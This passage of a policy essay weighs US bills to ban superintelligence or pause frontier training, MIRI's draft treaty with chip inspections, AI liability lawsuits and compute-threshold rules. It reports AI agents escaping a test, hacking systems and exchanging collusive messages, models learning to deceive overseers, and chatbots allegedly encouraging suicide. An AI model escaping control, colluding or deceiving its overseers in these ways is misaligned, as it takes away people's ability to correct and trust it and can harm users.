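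The moratorium would end only after Congress passed further laws and expressly terminated it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement, share the companies' wealth with the public, and let affected communities reject new data centres. The data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. The approval process would have to protect "privacy and civil rights" as well as "the future of humanity", so it could cover manipulation. But most of the other conditions are unrelated to losing control of AI, and Congress could satisfy all of them without forbidding superintelligence.

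Existing data centres could also keep running, and a rough calculation suggests that they would be enough. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 of them. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, the site takes this long to train a model with 10^25 operations:

10^25 / (14,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks

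A site that barely meets the bill's size test could therefore train a model that reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold in less than a month, or California's in about seven months. The moratorium would limit how fast the industry grows, particularly if courts counted replacing old chips as an upgrade, but it would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model on the hardware they already have.

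S. 4214 would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries guarantee union jobs in data centres, give local communities a veto and make companies get approval before release, so the ban would probably apply to nearly all of them, including American allies in Europe.

### The argument for a ban

The sponsors argue mostly from incidents and warnings. Their case is easier to assess as a series of premises:

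1. With the methods available, people could not reliably control a system that surpasses them at most mental work.
2. If they lost control of such a system, they could not undo the damage.
3. Developers could not find out in time whether a particular system is safe, because they would have to build it before testing it, and it could do harm during the tests.
4. Nobody should take a risk of this kind on everyone else's behalf when people can have many of AI's benefits without it.

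Therefore the law should forbid anyone to build such a system.

The evidence for the first premise comes from weaker systems. Sanders's office cites the Hugging Face breach, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If a company can't contain these agents, it will probably do worse with more capable ones. But the breach also had ordinary causes, such as missed warnings and a test without the usual safeguards, and better procedures might have prevented it.

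The second premise is plausible for a system that could copy itself widely and resist deletion, though the system would also need some tendency to do so.

Someone who favours S. 2938 would question the third premise. Capabilities may rise gradually, so that each model gives some warning about the next, and developers could stop when the warnings become serious enough. Supporters of a ban can reply that self-improving models might shorten the time between warning and disaster. They can also point out that OpenAI was running a test when its agents escaped.

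The fourth premise is a moral judgement, and some people inside the industry share it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Others think such warnings are another form of hype for the industry, as Axios notes, and would rather discuss AI's effects on a human scale. If they are right that superintelligence is a fantasy, banning it would sacrifice almost nothing, but the pause at 10^25 operations would still be a large sacrifice.

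Even if all four premises are true, they support a prohibition only until control methods improve, which is what Hinton, Bengio and the other signers asked for. A permanent ban is justified only if people will never learn to control such systems, or should not build them even if they could. The sponsors have offered much less evidence for either claim than for the four premises.

### What people would lose by waiting

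A superintelligence that people could control might cure diseases that have defeated human researchers, so a ban could cost lives too. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends less on the size of the risk than on how much the delay reduces it. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Suppose that it is 10% if companies go ahead now, that a delay would reduce it to 5%, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the lives saved by waiting would be, on average:

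(0.10 − 0.05) × 8 billion = 400 million

At 20 million deaths a year, a 20-year delay would lose as many lives as it saves. The last two assumptions are invented, and small changes to them change the result a lot. If a delay did nothing to reduce the risk, even one year would be too long. Counting the future generations who would never exist after an extinction could justify a delay of centuries. Supporters of the ban can reply that more limited AI could find some of the same cures, but this reply is weaker for the pause, which would also stop many of those systems.

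### If China continues

The objection Sanders and Casar hear most is that American restraint would let China take the lead. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry and elsewhere have opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

For superintelligence, this objection works only if the first premise is false. If nobody can control such a system, the country that builds it first doesn't win anything, so the US has no reason to race for it, though it would still have a reason to stop China from building one. The objection is much stronger for weaker systems, because a model can be useful to an army or a spy agency long before it threatens humanity. A pause at 10^25 operations would stop American companies from improving those models while Chinese companies carried on.

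The bill would make international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls part of American policy. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty, signed in 1987, allowed inspectors to visit the other side's bases, count the missiles and watch crews destroy them. AI models are harder to inspect because a copy of the weights fits on a few disks and looks like any other data. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is more modest than a joint ban.

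### A draft treaty and its inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in Sanders's pause. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 operations, so that a developer could not reach a forbidden level of capability by improving an old model.

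The draft relies on counting chips because the governments would not trust each other and chips are easier to find than software. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and large data centres use enough electricity to be noticed. Governments would track the chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. To find hidden sites, they would also use intelligence services and protect whistleblowers.

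The figure of 16 may seem absurdly low, but at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a hidden cluster of that size would need a long time to reach the limit:

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

Anyone cheating would therefore need many such clusters working together, which would make detection more likely. The main weakness is that some chips already sold may be in places no government has recorded.

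Growing efficiency is a more fundamental problem for any limit on computation. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a dangerous system needs C operations today, and the number needed falls by half every h years, it will come under a limit L after

years = h × log2(C / L)

Suppose building a superintelligence today would take 10^27 operations. If that requirement halves every year, it falls below the treaty's limit in about ten years and below the 10^25 threshold in under seven. If it halves every eight months, it falls below the treaty's limit in less than seven years. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would actually take, so a government could not tell how much of that time had already passed.

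MIRI's draft deals with this by also restricting research that would make training more efficient or help to build superintelligence. This would probably work better than a computation limit alone, but it would be much harder to verify, because a mathematician can think of a better training method without using a data centre. It would also require democracies to forbid some scientific work, which American researchers would certainly challenge under the First Amendment. MIRI acknowledges that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

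Even this treaty would do little about manipulation, because the small Llama model that became as persuasive as a much larger one took less computation to train than the treaty's limit.

### Slowing down is a different demand

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs pacing, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position. Sanders was clearly responding to such calls when he said that "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal" when racing towards a cliff.

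Amodei wants companies to keep developing more powerful systems, with more time for precautions, whereas the sponsors want some systems never to exist. They also disagree about who should decide. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei had said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require American companies to stop regardless of what others did.

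| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Only a new law | Bill, introduced 23 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing systems at or above 10^25 operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Same bill |
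| S. 2938 | Releasing models above 10^26 operations outside the evaluation programme | Taking part in the programme | Senate bill from 2025 |
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | New laws that expressly terminate it | Senate bill, introduced 25 March 2026 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; some research | Agreement that development can proceed safely | Private draft |
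| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Public appeal |
| Amodei's slower pace | No particular system | No fixed end | Public appeal |

Sanders's office argues that companies' promises are worth little. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said at some point that they would stop or pause if their systems advanced beyond their safeguards, but the office says none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which deactivated the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, but no law required it to. Casar added that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

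Some people who take superintelligence seriously still find the bill too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Slowing development makes sense if control is currently poor but tests will give enough warning, because companies could use the extra months to improve the tests. It doesn't help if the decisive failure will happen during a test, because it would only postpone that test by a year or two. Even slowing down may require legislation, because rival companies that agree to delay their products could be breaking competition law.

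## Who pays after an AI system has caused harm?

A ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots on sale, and some of them will hurt people. Liability law determines when the victims can make a company pay. Liability can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects a 10% chance of a $50 million judgment should be willing to spend up to $5 million to remove that chance. Senator Josh Hawley told a September 2026 hearing that developers who knew they would be liable for their agents would "pay a little bit more attention" to training them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

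Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In both cases the claimant sues a person or a company, since a model has no money. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said in a discussion in Congress about who is liable for AI agents, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*).

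Liability, unlike the laws on frontier models, does not depend on legislators listing the dangers in advance, but judges rule only on the cases that reach them. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that courts may therefore be slow to respond, and that existing law will not do enough to deter criminals from misusing AI.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, who had become obsessed with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had designed the app to be addictive, had made it seem like a real person, and had not adequately warned children or their parents. Garcia later testified for California's companion chatbot law.

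In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, she ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned defects in its design, not the content it expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

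At that point in a case, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that the app caused her son's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, on terms they did not publish. As a result, no jury will decide what caused the death, and no appeals court will review the ruling on speech. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

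The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. OpenAI says that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, that Adam's suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, and that he told the chatbot that people had ignored his cries for help.

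The misuse argument looks weak, because manufacturers are often liable for misuse they could have foreseen. OpenAI's terms forbid such questions, which suggests that the company did foresee them. The argument about his earlier history is harder to answer, because it concerns what caused his death.

Raine does not appear to have reached a verdict or a settlement by early December 2026. A California court has combined more than a dozen suits over ChatGPT, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

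### The American bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat every AI system as a product, which would settle whether an app is one. Claimants could sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would have to pay for such a defect even if it "exercised all possible care".

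To prove careless design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Garcia, for example, might have pointed to a version of the app that stopped the role-play and gave the number of a crisis line whenever a child mentioned suicide. The bill does not repeat this requirement for strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether it applies there.

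The bill counts unexpected behaviour as part of a system's design, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody programmed it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. This matters because one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports.

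If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe whatever the developer would have owed. This gives victims someone to sue. But a dentist who licensed a booking assistant might have to pay for a defect she couldn't see or fix. The bill would let her recover the money from the developer, but she couldn't collect it if the developer had none.

An August 2026 record on PolicyRisk lists four senators backing the bill and no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse in January unless someone reintroduces it, and Durbin is retiring. Senator Marsha Blackburn's long draft law contains very similar liability rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

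Two other proposals followed the agent break-ins of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would apply the federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

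If this had been the law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. The dispute would have been over whether its isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard. Speakers at the discussion Keith attended warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Their warning is a good reason to be cautious about imprisoning developers for what they had "reason to know", but a weaker reason not to make the company pay for the damage.

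Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties, such as Hugging Face, to sue developers. Crowell & Moring describe both proposals as ways to sue over hacking, in which case neither would help the Raines.

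Opponents worry about making developers pay for what other people do. Under a light-touch federal framework described in The Fulcrum, developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Exempting developers seems fair when a criminal has gone to great lengths to get around good safeguards, but it is less fair when the developer could have cheaply stopped an obvious misuse. A court applying a negligence rule can distinguish between these cases.

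### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive. The revised directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on sale by that date will generally stay under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it.

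Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts can order a company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A European family in the Raines' position could claim under it. Nadia could not, because she lost only money when a lie about the stock led her to buy the sofa in Lyon. Hugging Face could not either, because only individuals can claim.

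A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue for negligence under national law, which in some countries covers purely financial losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

The proposal would have done little about manipulation. Courts could have presumed that a company's carelessness caused its AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. According to its recitals, there was also no need to cover cases in which a system only gave advice and a person then acted on it.

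### Who would have done it anyway?

A court deciding a manipulation claim needs to know what the victim would have done without the chatbot. Chat logs contain every word of the conversation, a fuller record than most victims of manipulation can produce, but they do not show what else was happening in the victim's life.

The facts vary from case to case. OpenAI can point to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, says he had no history of mental illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family also says police investigators named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. OpenAI could still question whether the chatbot's influence can be separated from that of the philosophers he was discussing.

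The same conversations with an AI system can also raise more than one question about causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside his mother's estate's suit in state court. Legal Newsline reports that the judge did so partly because whether ChatGPT caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide are not necessarily the same question.

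American civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, and this standard works badly for small effects on many people. Imagine that 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a worthless investment fund. Without its encouragement 100 of them would buy, and with it 150 do. The chatbot caused 50 of the 150 purchases:

50 / 150 ≈ 33%

If the buyers have no other evidence, each has only a one-in-three chance of being someone the chatbot persuaded, so all 150 lose in court and the company pays nothing. If 250 people had bought, the chatbot would have persuaded 150 of them, or 60%, and all 250 could win, including the 100 who would have bought anyway. The persuasion experiments mostly found modest average effects, so many real cases may resemble the first.

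Evidence about an individual buyer can strengthen her case. Someone who types that she will think about it for a week, then buys two minutes after the chatbot invents a deadline, has a much better case than the average buyer. Courts could also award each buyer a third of the loss, so that the company pays roughly the right total, but American courts rarely do this outside certain medical cases.

The AI LEAD Act's definition of harm includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person", so a victim of serious manipulation would not also have to show an injury or a financial loss. But she would still have to prove that the chatbot distorted her behaviour. The bill lets courts infer a defect from the kind of incident that a defect ordinarily causes. This would be little help to someone who made a bad investment after talking to a chatbot, because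 people also make bad investments without one.

### When the damage is more than the company can pay

Proving the cause may be easier after a catastrophe, for instance if logs show an agent shutting down a power grid. The trouble is that a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Take a developer that could pay at most $30 billion and whose model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard would cost $2 billion and halve that chance. For everyone together, the safeguard is worth buying:

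0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The developer, however, saves only what it would have had to pay:

0.005 × $30 billion = $150 million

A developer that cares only about money will not spend $2 billion to save $150 million. It would buy the safeguard to avoid damages only if victims could collect more than $400 billion, since 0.005 × $400 billion = $2 billion. If the harm were human extinction, the worst case, nobody would be left to sue.

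The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. This would make it easier for victims to win by sparing them a long argument about how the model worked, but the developer would still have only $30 billion to pay them.

Compulsory insurance could add to that sum. An insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous model, so the developer would pay for some of the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If the law required $100 billion of cover and the insurer priced it accurately, the safeguard would save the developer another $500 million in premiums, bringing the total saving to $650 million, which is still not enough. Cover for the full $1 trillion would be enough, but no insurer could credibly promise to pay it. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes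 on which to base a price.

The panel Keith describes discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear accident law. Nuclear operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute to a common fund. A similar fund would give AI companies a reason to monitor each other's safety, since each would have to help pay for a rival's accident. But the nuclear scheme provides only about $16 billion and caps operators' liability at that amount. A cap that low would leave victims or taxpayers to bear most of the trillion-dollar loss.

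Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's actual loss, could make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using them in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. In the example, ordinary damages leave out this much of the expected harm:

0.01 × ($1 trillion − $30 billion) = $9.7 billion

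If the same weakness also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident with $200 million in damage, a court would have to add $19.4 billion in punitive damages to make up the difference, which the developer could pay. If the safeguard also halved the chance of the smaller accident, it would save the developer about $5 billion in expected damages, so it would be worth buying.

But $19.4 billion is 97 times the victims' loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the loss will rarely be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil's proposal would apply to developers whose systems revealed a danger only through bad luck. The judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a small error in that estimate would change the award by billions of dollars. The method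 also fails if the weakness causes no smaller accident before the catastrophe.

One argument for the criminal penalties in Hawley and Murphy's bill is that a prison sentence does not depend on how much money a company has. An executive who would risk the shareholders' $30 billion might not risk ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show what he knew or should have known, which would require records from before the disaster.

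## Should rules apply to training, to the company, or to release and use?

Liability and criminal penalties mostly apply after someone has been hurt. A legislature that wants companies to take precautions earlier has to choose what triggers that duty: the training of a large model, the size of the company, the release of a product, or a particular use of it. The choice determines who must comply and how much can go wrong before the duty applies.

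Rules that apply early, such as during training, can prevent harm, but they affect good and bad uses alike. Rules that apply later, such as at the point of use, can be more precise because the harm is visible, though someone may already have suffered it. Curl and Rozenshtein include both considerations among seven factors that legislators should weigh, and warn that few choices avoid tradeoffs. They expect a rule to work better the more precisely legislators identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

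A limit on training might keep a consultancy that wants to swing a referendum from getting a model that argues well, but it would also keep that model from every teacher who wanted it. A ban on fake accounts would still let teachers use the model, but the consultancy may reach a million voters before anyone enforces the ban.

### The case for rules on training

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which was vetoed, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, and MIRI's draft treaty all apply to training, when a model acquires its dangerous abilities and habits. Once the weights exist, a thief can copy them and the developer can use them. If the developer publishes them, nobody can take them back.

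Training also involves the fewest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars developing frontier systems. Inspectors could visit all of these firms, but they could not watch the hundreds of millions of people who use the systems.

Rules on use cannot fully replace rules that apply earlier. A hospital that buys a model is unlikely to discover that the model learned during training to deceive its overseers, so requiring the hospital to check would achieve little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this point, although they oppose using computation as the main trigger for rules.

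The argument for rules that apply before harm occurs is strongest when the harm can't be undone. If a system might kill thousands of people or escape permanently, a rule that applies only after someone has been harmed comes too late. The argument is weaker for a furniture shop's false countdown timer, which a regulator can stop after the first complaints.

### What is wrong with compute thresholds

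Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. Laws often rely on such approximations, so the roughness alone is not a serious objection. The bigger problem is that computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

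As training methods improve, dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. At the same time each operation gets cheaper, so more ordinary models rise above it. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, reaching California's threshold takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this training run costs about $140 million. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million four years later, and companies far behind the leaders could afford it. An amendment to SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting models that cost $100 million or less to train, but that would also exempt an efficient and dangerous model that cost $90 million.

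Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation when someone uses it, and a threshold for training computation does not count this. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when given more time. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That may overstate the gain, but a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

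Fine-tuning causes similar difficulties. When governments first adopted these thresholds, pre-training took roughly 99% of a model's training computation. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the share used after pre-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. A law can count this computation, as California's does, but a small amount of well-chosen training may improve a model more than a large amount of ordinary training.

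It is unclear which computation should count towards a training limit. If a developer uses one model to write a trillion words of training material for the next, the law has to specify whether the computation used to write it counts towards the new model's total. It also has to cover training runs that crash and restart, experiments that fail, and models that continue learning after release. A developer just under the limit would favour the answers that keep it there, and regulators would have to audit its records to check its total. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

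Guidance like the European Commission's can settle some of these questions, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold, which helps with models like o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold that legislators choose now. A threshold would then still cover the frontier, but it would also cover a growing number of other models, and regulators with few experts would have to divide those experts' time among all of them.

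Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive. But this would give developers a reason not to test for the ability, since only developers that found it would face new duties. California's companion chatbot law similarly gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

### What the persuasion experiments imply

The case against training-computation thresholds is much stronger for manipulation. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, different fine-tuning could make more difference to a model's persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in training computation. So could a better instruction, which requires no training.

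If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold enough to cover the small Llama model from those experiments, the threshold would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. The duties would also fall on Meta, which trained the original model, rather than on whoever taught it to pick persuasive replies.

Counting the computation spent on each conversation would not help either. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it writes 12 drafts of 400 tokens before every reply, ten million replies take

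2 × (8 × 10^9) × 12 × 400 × 10^7 ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

This figure leaves out the computation for reading the conversation and scoring the drafts, but it is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A campaign could therefore argue with a whole electorate and still use far less computation than one large training run.

Thresholds may still be useful against weapons or loss of control. An agent that breaks into a company's network needs to plan, write code and recover from mistakes over many steps, and large developers' newest models are generally better at this. But that lead may be short if Matt Suiche is right about what older models can do.

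### The case for rules on the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, propose regulating the company. Their illustrative text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the developer's activities as a whole, whatever the size of a particular model.

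Some proponents of regulating AI companies compare them to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight. They can approve each drug separately, since a drugmaker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI products are more like bank accounts because developers keep changing them, attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards, and a failure in one model can spread to others.

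Company rules can also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, which a law that applied to each model separately could miss. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that reviews releases. Dozens of small models working together might do what one large model can. A capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

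Regulating the company also means officials don't have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. A law that required a report on every new model would have to define which adjustments count, and a strict definition would require a report for every minor change. A company rule could instead require disclosure at regular intervals, with an extra report before any decision likely to add major capabilities or a serious risk.

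The trigger does not determine how strict the rules are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from disclosure, to having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. They say they may disagree with each other about which would be best.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting a $1.8 billion research budget between two subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already let officials treat companies under common control as one. Few companies develop frontier AI, so the split would be easy to notice.

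Dangerous models outside the largest companies are harder to deal with. If a firm spending $50 million could build a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, the $1 billion spending trigger would miss it. Efficiency gains therefore weaken spending triggers as well as compute thresholds, although they are less likely to free a company that already spends billions from the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing and using capable models would threaten personal liberty, so they suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack.

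Existing rules already combine regulation of models with regulation of companies. California's heavier duties depend on the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue, but several of them cover the company's wider conduct, such as how it protects employees who report dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws that use a model-based trigger but impose company-wide duties are a sensible intermediate step.

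### The case for rules on release and use

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, compares AI to an electric motor, which can power a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He would regulate the applications people build with AI. Governor Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing the bill, objecting that it did not account for whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting.

Rules on use have clear advantages against manipulation. Legislators already know they want to stop fake therapists, invented deadlines and fraudsters who pose as relatives. They can forbid these without restricting researchers who train models but never offer them to anyone. The rules also apply whether the model is large or small, foreign or domestic, and however the developer trained it, because the amount of computation behind a lie makes no difference to the person deceived.

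Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that these rules can be more burdensome than rules on developers, because far more people have to follow them. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans or other services. On their reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

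Colorado passed a law of this general kind in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht warns of this pattern, in which each interest group asks for its own restriction, the restrictions pile up, and the backlash removes useful protections along with the rest.

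These examples count more against broad rules on use than against narrow ones. China's requirement that companion chatbots let users leave is a narrow rule on use, and a company can follow it without assessing anything.

Leicht's deeper objection is that the same abilities produce the benefits and the harms. The patience and general knowledge that make a model a good tutor also make it a good assistant for a criminal. Rules written for one harm at a time leave nobody responsible for weighing the benefits against the harms. He would concentrate rules on developers, computing power and other inputs, and accept that some preventable scams and crimes will happen. That is a lot to ask of the victims, particularly since a legislature can put a duty on large developers and also punish scams. He would answer that legislators have limited political capital for AI.

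He also argues that product rules miss harm that builds up across many products. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and no test of one product would have revealed it. The same could be true of companion chatbots. But a spending trigger or a limit on computation would not have revealed the harm to teenagers either. Someone would have had to follow them for years after the products came out.

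### Before anyone outside has access

A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Such a model may already be writing the company's software, securing its network or helping to train its successor. If it has learned to work against its developers' intentions, it could pass that fault on to its successor before any customer has used either model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend both on the model and on the staff, trading strategies and other systems the company combined with it.

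Leicht considers this gap reason enough to be cautious about product rules. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create such a gap through its definition of "deploy": making a frontier model available to a third party, except to develop or assess it. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, so a developer that used a model only internally for a year and then replaced it would never have to publish one.

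Other parts of the same draft also apply to models that haven't been released. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers' safety frameworks would have to cover decisions about internal use too. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, whether or not the developer has released it. Legislators can therefore tie one duty to release without tying every duty to it.

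Supporters of release rules can reply that ordinary law already applies inside a laboratory. Hacking is a crime there too, and a company whose careless test damages someone else's network can be sued. They can also argue that research needs freedom, since a doctoral student who tests whether a small model lies should not have to notify the government. That is a good reason to exempt the student, but not a company with a thousand agents connected to its network. A company-level trigger can distinguish between the two.

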